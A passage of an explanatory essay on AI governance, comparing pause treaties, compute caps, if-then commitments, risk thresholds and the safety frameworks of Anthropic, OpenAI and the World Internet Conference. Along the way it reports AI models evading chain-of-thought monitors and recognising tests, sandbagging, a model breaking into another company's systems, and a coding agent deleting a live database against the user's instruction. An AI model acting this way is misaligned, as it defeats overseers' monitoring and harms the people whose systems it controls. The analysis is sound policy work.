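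Only an international laboratory called MAGIC could continue research above the cap, under tight security. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Governments would practise using it, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti hoped most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not.

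The MIRI draft is much more detailed about chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, roughly half their top speed at standard precision, they would need only two weeks to reach 10²² operations but about four years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it would have trouble breaking the outright ban. People could continue to use existing models and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The halt might last decades, and the conditions for ending it could include a research field with years of success in solving problems of AI control.

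Casar said the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky has long been concerned about such AI. Under the bill, a new department could order companies to disconnect or disable a dangerous system. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

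The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has already changed once. Their early summary covered systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. The version they unveiled covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

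Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. It remains in committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari has since urged Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. They would also need the signature of the president, who told the United Nations in September that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

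### If one country keeps going

An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Gan also starts from a six-month gap but estimates that catching up would take 12 months, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and has less left to learn as it draws closer. Sanders and Casar propose to deal with Chinese competition through export controls and international agreements, so their bill needs something like the MIRI treaty to work for long.

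A pause that both countries joined would last longer, but Gan shows how it could weaken even while both complied. If they froze their models but kept buying chips, a follower that secretly resumed work later would reach the frozen frontier sooner because it would have more chips. In Gan's model, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. More intensive monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it costs more. Once catching up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than a country gains from the pause.

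Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also commit to matching safety research and can verify it, the pause lasts 25.5 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. They show why an agreement might need to limit chips as well as training. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these changes alone would support. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier bill from Sanders, would address the growth of computing power directly by halting new data centres.

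Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments dismantle existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. If a state openly pursued superintelligence, they propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalating to other means of disrupting the work. They leave those means vague, and some could start a war. A threat that deters a small country may not be credible against China or the United States, so the treaty depends on both wanting it to last.

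### The inspectors' powers

Chips are bulky and come from a few suppliers, so they are far easier to track than ideas. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if governments control only computing power, AI will still improve through better data and algorithms. The paper leaves open which research to forbid. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to dangerous research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is much less intrusive than Bostrom's neck-worn cameras, but states would still be tracking scientists because of what they know. Restricting research is also probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a few people can work out a new algorithm without leaving much trace.

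Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* raises a different worry about the Sanders–Casar bill. It accepts that the dangers deserve serious attention but objects that a cabinet-level agency would decide which advanced systems may proceed, and that politicians could misuse this power. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their treaty by saying that the present course is worse, because the first obedient superintelligence could end up under the control of one to ten people. That is a good reason to want some public authority over AI, but it does little to reassure someone who expects an administration to approve its friends' models and block its critics'. The safeguards they mention, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries, matter more for that concern.

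### Rules written too soon

The short history of compute limits already illustrates the risk of setting a rule early. Miotti's cap of 10²⁴ operations, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT, would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used roughly four and five times as many. By 2025 anyone could download both models, and neither has caused the catastrophe the cap was supposed to prevent. Supporters can fairly say that the limit included a safety margin because nobody knew where the danger began. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure in 2025 for that reason, knowing that existing models had passed it. Both plans let officials move the limit later, and the Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department adjust its own limit every year. Even so, a regulator who sees no harm above the old limit will find it hard to tell whether the margin was too wide or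 the world was lucky.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that governments start with a smaller commitment. They would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI everywhere, before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt but think that people who doubt the danger should want the option too. If there turned out to be no danger, the world would have paid for inspectors and chip records without giving up any AI models.

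Scher and colleagues give reasons not to wait long before using the Off Switch. As chips spread and states build secret facilities, a halt becomes harder to verify. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more invasive inspection. Countries would also have to negotiate over whether to use the switch after warning signs appear, unless they had already signed a treaty requiring them to use it when a stated trigger occurs.

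## The case for agreeing in advance what will trigger action

People who take the middle view want governments and companies to sign an agreement, before anyone knows whether the danger is real, on which signs will trigger action and what that action will be. The parties would argue about what to do while there was still time to think, and in an emergency they would only have to decide whether an agreed sign had appeared. Governments already have triggers of this kind for asteroids and epidemics.

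The main benefit of agreeing in advance is a faster response. Suppose a halt takes twelve months to negotiate and two to carry out, and the first usable sign of danger comes six months before the point of no return. Governments that start negotiating when they see the sign will finish eight months too late. If they had already agreed on the halt, they would finish with four months to spare.

Such an agreement may also be easier to reach than a ban, because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can sign the same text. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that those who expect the danger soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come would expect to do little more than run tests. The agreement gets harder to keep once the trigger seems close, because the doubters then have to accept the safeguards too.

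### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on a promise that companies could adopt. The company states which safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and promises to delay the model if they are not. Anthropic was the first to adopt the idea, in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's policy followed.

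*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) proposed putting the same structure into law, with requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. The rules would tighten if AI advanced fast and relax if progress slowed, so a legislature could pass them without first deciding whose forecast to believe. Governments would have to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Company promises would fill the gap until the laws were ready.

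Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment works through one if-then commitment in detail. The trigger, or tripwire capability, is a model's ability to act as an expert adviser to someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give them a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%, two safeguards become compulsory. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later set out six candidate tripwires.

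Nobody can test this ability directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests instead ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that answers badly is unlikely to help much, but one that answers well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the safeguards becoming compulsory when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

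### A treaty with a condition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) extended the idea to states. It reviewed earlier plans, including Miotti's, and outlined a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, development continues by default, and work on a model has to stop only after an adverse finding.

A model would come under the treaty when its training used more than a set amount of computing power. National testing institutes like Britain's would set this threshold, decide how to count computing power towards it, and revise it over time. Crossing the threshold would trigger an examination but would not in itself stop the model.

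The institutes or other public bodies would then test the model during development, at intervals the institutes had approved. These testers would have much more access than an ordinary user, up to inspecting the model's internal workings and training it further to see what abilities this brought out. Accredited private firms would audit the developer, checking its defences against theft, its risk management procedures and whether its staff took safety seriously.

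The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. They could require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure that development paused. To catch developers who trained models in secret, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and officials would track chip sales, monitor energy use and inspect sites. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and unlike Miotti's plan, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

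Much of this outline is unfinished. It leaves the compute limit to further research, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements and use. The outline puts no number on "unacceptable risk" and has no rule for ending a pause. Some proposed methods for checking chips need more research. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

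The outline also doesn't settle what happens when the institutes can't determine whether a model is safe enough, which may well be the usual result. They must be convinced that the model is safe enough, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it is not.

Scholefield and colleagues also concede that people may respond only to concrete harm, which is a problem for any agreement made in advance. They want companies to be required to report incidents in the meantime.

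### Risk or capability

Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. A risk threshold instead sets how much harm is too much, based on both its likelihood and its severity. For example, a rule might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

A risk threshold and a capability threshold can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose that releasing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in 10,000. Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected loss of one life a year. If sellers of synthetic DNA then screened their customers better and halved that added chance, the expected loss would fall to half a life a year, although the model's capabilities would not change. The model might then qualify for release under a risk threshold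 but not under a capability threshold.

Other dangerous industries often use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see several advantages in doing the same for AI. A risk threshold directly addresses what society cares about. It lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly. And if the company sets the acceptable level of risk beforehand, it can't choose a level to fit the estimate afterward.

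Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare by nature. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce an estimate just below the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and deciding whether to go ahead based mainly on whether a model has those capabilities. They would give risk estimates more weight as the estimates improve.

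*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts more weight on risk estimates from the start. A risk tier is a band of expected harm, with responses fixed in advance for every system that falls into it. A 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for minor harms the figures might be 85% and 95%. The memo recommends that risk managers assign tiers from numerical estimates where possible. Where they can't, as perhaps with loss of control, they would describe harmful scenarios and judge how far each has come about. They would rely on capabilities alone only when neither method works.

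The memo's case for numerical triggers is strongest in cybersecurity. Attackers using AI will probably break into weakly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small losses should come first, and existing reporting schemes will record many of them. Biological weapons offer no comparable series of small attacks, so Koessler and colleagues' approach seems safer there. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, and Jonas Schuett worked on both.

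It also matters whether rivals can accept a trigger's result under pressure. Two governments can run the same capability test and compare scores. If they had to estimate a risk instead, they could disagree about the number of terrorists, the quality of police work and much else, which would reopen the argument the trigger was supposed to settle. They could still use risk estimates years earlier, when deciding where to set the capability threshold.

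Both kinds of threshold still require someone to decide how much danger people should accept. Even in established industries, official limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Both papers recommend that governments make the final decision for AI, though companies now largely decide for themselves.

### Rewriting the threshold

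Whoever sets a threshold may be tempted to change it as it comes near. Anthropic's first policy implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Williams and Freund describe the other changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Protection against theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but kept one for models that could fit two years of AI progress into a single year. It then revised the policy four more times in under five months, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

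Critics felt misled, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. Competition was part of the company's reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive saw no sense in binding the company alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

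Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He said he had never meant these policies to make one company stop while others continued. He meant them to get companies working on safeguards and to test rules that governments might later impose on everyone. His Carnegie paper supports this account. In it, he warned that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low and suggested an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to take the lead. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic is right about what "commitment" means, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people think the promise was binding. They still think it better for a company to admit its limits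 than to leave in place a promise it won't honour.

The same policy did work when the response was less burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, or something very like it, the company would not have made its models as resistant to such misuse. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, which would have been far more burdensome, but this did not rule out restraint. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

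Supporters of a treaty can answer that this history is a reason to bind everyone. A company can rewrite its own policy at will, while a state that wants weaker terms has to persuade the other members or openly withdraw. The terms would still need to change over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power. A treaty could let officials tighten a limit immediately but require notice and the other members' consent to loosen it. That would protect against members quietly weakening the limits, though some states might refuse to sign a treaty that was so hard to relax.

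### When tests cannot rule a danger out

A trigger works best when a test gives a clear yes or no, but AI tests often don't. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

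The same problem arose with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In one, the company judged that its newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both judgments can be true, but a treaty would have to specify which one counts.

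Vague wording makes the problem worse. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI if a model appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Anyone who had made that promise could easily say they had meant something more serious.

One option is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever tests can't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers and demand large safety margins, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Acting on doubt would, however, cause more false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that testers can't rule out danger in any of those 5 or in 19 of the 95 harmless ones. The rule would catch every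 dangerous model, but 19 of the 24 models affected would be harmless. That may be tolerable if the response is better security, but if it is a worldwide halt, support for the rule might not last beyond the first few cases.

This suggests triggering less burdensome measures when there is doubt and more burdensome ones on stronger evidence. Anthropic has planned a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with the risk. The most burdensome measures remain difficult to trigger in time, since strong evidence may come late. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold would be reached early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for calls for global action to have a realistic chance.

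### Who does the measuring

Karnofsky also describes applying the old policy from inside Anthropic. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it was not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Still, testers have more reason to avoid a finding when it triggers a harsher response. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk.

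Anthropic tried to fix this by weakening the link between what it finds and what it must do in response. It now publishes regular risk reports, and Karnofsky expects them to be more honest because a bad result no longer forces the company to stop. He may be right, but a finding is no longer a trigger if nobody has to act on it. Outsiders must also still take much of what the reports say on trust, because independent experts have to review them only in limited circumstances.

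The conditional treaty keeps the same response but changes who does the testing. Public institutes would test for the most dangerous abilities, and Bengio and colleagues would let outside auditors in from the start of a model's development. Developers may still be better at drawing out their own models' abilities, so the auditors would need their help. For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

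Government testing still leaves some conflict of interest. Security rules may allow only American officials to examine the inner workings of an American model, so other countries would have to accept the results of officials whose government might lose its lead if they reported a danger. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states. The institution could confirm how much computing power a developer had used more easily than it could judge the model's abilities, which would require much deeper access to commercial and military secrets.

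### Dangers that no test picks up

Tests may miss some dangers. In Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI, a model could pass from slow gains to runaway growth between two rounds of testing. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave well because they recognise a test, and that later improvements can give a model abilities it lacked when it was tested. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

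Triggers chosen for known dangers can give some protection against unforeseen ones, because many different dangers call for the same safeguards. Good security around model weights, for example, would help against both. Officials can also act before testing a finished model. Caputo and colleagues would assign each system a provisional tier before its main training begins, using the planned computing power, data and design to forecast its abilities. This gives more warning, but such forecasts are weakest for the sudden jumps in ability that make early action attractive. As officials lower the limits for each tier to be safe, they come closer to the advance restrictions that Scher and colleagues want.

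Karnofsky accepts that triggers may be the wrong tool for harms that build up gradually. He thinks these may be too hard to plan for and that it may be best to notice them and react. Some are standing conditions, meaning continuing harms that are small in each case, spread over many people and not marked by a single starting event. Scholefield and colleagues likewise leave inequality and labour market disruption outside their treaty. If a government tied a response to a figure such as a rise in unemployment, people would already have been losing their jobs for some time before the figure was reached, and halting a new model would not bring those jobs back.

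## Which features of a risk decide the response

Triggers suit some dangers better than others, so anyone with a long list of AI risks has to sort them before choosing a response. In November 2026, the expert group of the World Internet Conference published a sorting scheme for governments, companies and others who manage AI risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the narrower purpose of deciding which abilities of the company's own models call for special safeguards. The two schemes treat some of the gravest risks quite differently.

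### Urgency and potential consequences

The World Internet Conference experts judge each situation by its urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The experts compare situations by weighing public evidence and set no numerical thresholds for either.

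Where urgency is high but each incident is fairly local, the recommended response is to act quickly to stop the harm from spreading. Platforms and institutions share reports so that they can spot similar incidents, warn people who may be affected and help victims get a remedy. A deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) can fit this case. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake video falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and the platform took it down after people reported it. A similar video could move into a different category if it fooled enough voters on polling day to alter the result, which would be very hard to undo.

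When the effects may be widespread but build up gradually, the experts recommend long-term monitoring, with early adjustments to training, job support or teaching. They cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better while practising, but after losing access to the tutor they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. Schools have time to respond to such a result by changing the tool or the lessons.

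When a risk is urgent and its consequences could be both widespread and hard to reverse, safeguards should come before deployment. Developers test the model for dangerous abilities and have red teams attack it to find weaknesses. Depending on the results, they may strengthen safeguards, restrict use or postpone release. They also keep a way for people to take over from the system or return to an earlier version. For work that could lead towards superintelligence, the experts want caution in research as well, until developers have established that the systems are safe and controllable.

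Everything else falls under routine management, which means quality checks, human review and user feedback. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes. The platform then introduced protections such as separating test and live databases. A single mistake like this is mostly a matter for the company and its supplier, but a cluster of similar mistakes, or the use of such agents in hospitals, would call for a new assessment.

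The experts define urgency to include both harm that people suffer now and a shortage of time to prevent later harm. Fraud is urgent because it happens every day. Loss of control has caused little harm so far, so it counts as urgent only if people would have very little time to stop it. Under the same scheme, someone who expects it to develop over decades could choose long-term monitoring, while someone who expects it to take weeks would demand safeguards first. The scheme gives them common terms but does not resolve their dispute about warning time. The experts' summary partly avoids this problem by recommending safeguards before deployment wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, without mentioning urgency.

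### OpenAI's criteria and levels

OpenAI begins with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then applies five criteria to the risk that a capability creates:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
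- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario would reach the level of harm defined above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI measures it for every major release and prepares safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. The current categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

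Some capabilities fail at least one criterion but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI puts these in Research Categories, where it works out how the harm might happen and tries to develop tests. These categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, deliberately do badly on tests ("sandbagging"), undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown.

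Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. It has committed to halting further development if it has not yet specified sufficient safeguards for a Critical model.

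A model rated High for biological and chemical risk could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. A model rated Critical could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means that the model is a superhuman research agent, or that it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

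OpenAI uses automated tests to look for signs that a model has reached a threshold, and can follow them with slower studies by experts. Better tools and instructions often draw better performance from the same model, so the company treats these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

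OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised policy divided AI safety and security experts.

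This clause makes some sense because one company's refusal prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But whereas one developer's failed test stops the others in *Coordinated Pausing*, here a careless developer's release can let a more careful developer lower its standards. If a rival blocked half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

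OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still using the April 2025 categories and levels in November 2026. It had announced in August that it would revise them, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the word "evolve" and said the new version would bring together safeguards across training and deployment. By November the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

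### Five risks in both schemes

OpenAI names pathogens and AI research in its list. The other placements below follow from each scheme's definitions, and some are debatable.

| Risk | World Internet Conference | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Rapid response: frequent and easy to copy, but local in each case | Outside both lists: a single fraud falls far short of severe harm |
| Job loss | Long-term monitoring: widespread effects that build up over time | Outside both lists: gradual, and open to remedies such as retraining |
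| Engineered pathogens | Safeguards before deployment: fast, widespread and hard to reverse | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Safeguards before deployment, with ways to take over or shut down | Mostly researched |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Safeguards before deployment, with caution in research if it could lead to superintelligence | Tracked |

The two schemes lead to the same conclusion about pathogens, which have an identifiable route to mass death and leave little time to act. They differ on deepfake fraud. The World Internet Conference experts consider the problem more urgent when fraud is frequent, while OpenAI doesn't count anything criminals could already do in 2021 as net new. Both approaches suit their purposes, because a government has to help current victims, while OpenAI is deciding what its next model would add. OpenAI's list is therefore not a ranking of the harms AI does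 to society.

Job loss could well meet OpenAI's financial test. If a million people each lost $50,000 a year for four years, they would lose $200 billion. OpenAI's criteria still exclude it because it is gradual and governments can do something about it, though they may not. The evidence is also better suited to monitoring than to triggering intervention. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research that found the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, and in the same industries employment rose among people in their fifties. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

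OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but dropped it in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria. The company said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that it would deal with them through usage rules and misuse investigations. This approach is reasonable for a fake campaign video, but less convincing for a future model that could change the minds of most people in a country. Such an ability might do severe and lasting damage, and the model's developer would be in the best position to find it before release.

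### Grave risks that nobody can measure

The schemes disagree most seriously about loss of control. The World Internet Conference experts would put safeguards first because the consequences could be irreversible. OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy into its Research Categories in 2025, saying that its accounts of how they would cause harm were not yet mature enough for tracking. A grave risk can therefore get weaker treatment than a lesser one because researchers understand it less.

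OpenAI has a practical reason for requiring measurement, because a threshold that nobody can test gives false comfort, and a company could interpret it however it liked. Nuclear weapons could clearly cause severe harm, but much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study whether its models would help someone build one. A bomb maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which gives some independent protection. A model that copied itself onto other computers would face no comparable shortage of materials.

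OpenAI attaches some precautions to the Research Categories. If a model may be sandbagging, the company must either work around this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. If a model can act on its own for long periods and is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. These precautions are useful, but several depend on OpenAI first noticing an ability that it has trouble testing for.

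Dangerous abilities may also become harder to measure as they grow. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights two findings that OpenAI published in November 2026 about GPT-6.2 Astra, then its newest model. The model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A risk could therefore stop meeting the measurability criterion because the model had become more dangerous. Measurability is useful for deciding which tests to run, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much caution to take.

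The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but found the planned safeguards inadequate and noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered them. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework required only stronger security. OpenAI did more than this for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first such model it released. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for increasing monitoring and checking the model's alignment, but did not expect these steps to be enough when it mattered most.

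Lawmakers have already filled part of the gap. California and the European Union require developers to explain how they manage certain catastrophic risks, and OpenAI responded with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

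The document describes three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted to. A model in the highest tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and hides its behaviour so well that monitors cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and it prefers to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release. But it says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI consistently did the same for loss of control, a model would not be judged less risky because good tests were lacking.

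OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. If developers could not follow what a model was doing, that alone would be a reason to hold back. Developers would compare capabilities partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal depends on rival companies accepting the same standard, and a developer would have to disclose figures it might prefer to keep secret.

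The World Internet Conference's scheme does not require risks to be measurable, so it avoids downgrading a risk for lack of tests. But its experts still rely on tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether a model may go ahead. If those tests are inconclusive, officials have to decide whether doubt counts for or against release, a problem that Scholefield and colleagues' treaty left open.

### Different reasons for monitoring

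People recommend monitoring for very different reasons. Hanson favoured a small group of watchers because he thought the danger was distant. The World Internet Conference experts recommend long-term monitoring for gradual harms, which governments can observe and correct over time. OpenAI researches self-replication but does not track it, because it cannot yet assess the danger well enough to do so.

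The monitors' task differs for each reason. Hanson's watchers mainly have to notice when powerful AI is getting close. Monitoring job loss requires regular statistics by occupation and age group, and officials can respond in small steps from the beginning. When nobody can measure a danger, the most urgent task is to develop a test, and until then nobody knows how much time is left.

Monitoring alone is easiest to defend for gradual harms, because mistakes can still be corrected later. The argument that a risk is too distant to act on depends on a forecast, and Hanson's forecast has held up poorly. A lack of measurements is not a reason to think that waiting is safe. If a government tracked job loss and AI self-replication through the same annual report, it would probably learn a good deal about employment but might discover self-replication only after an accident.

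### An illustration of the costs

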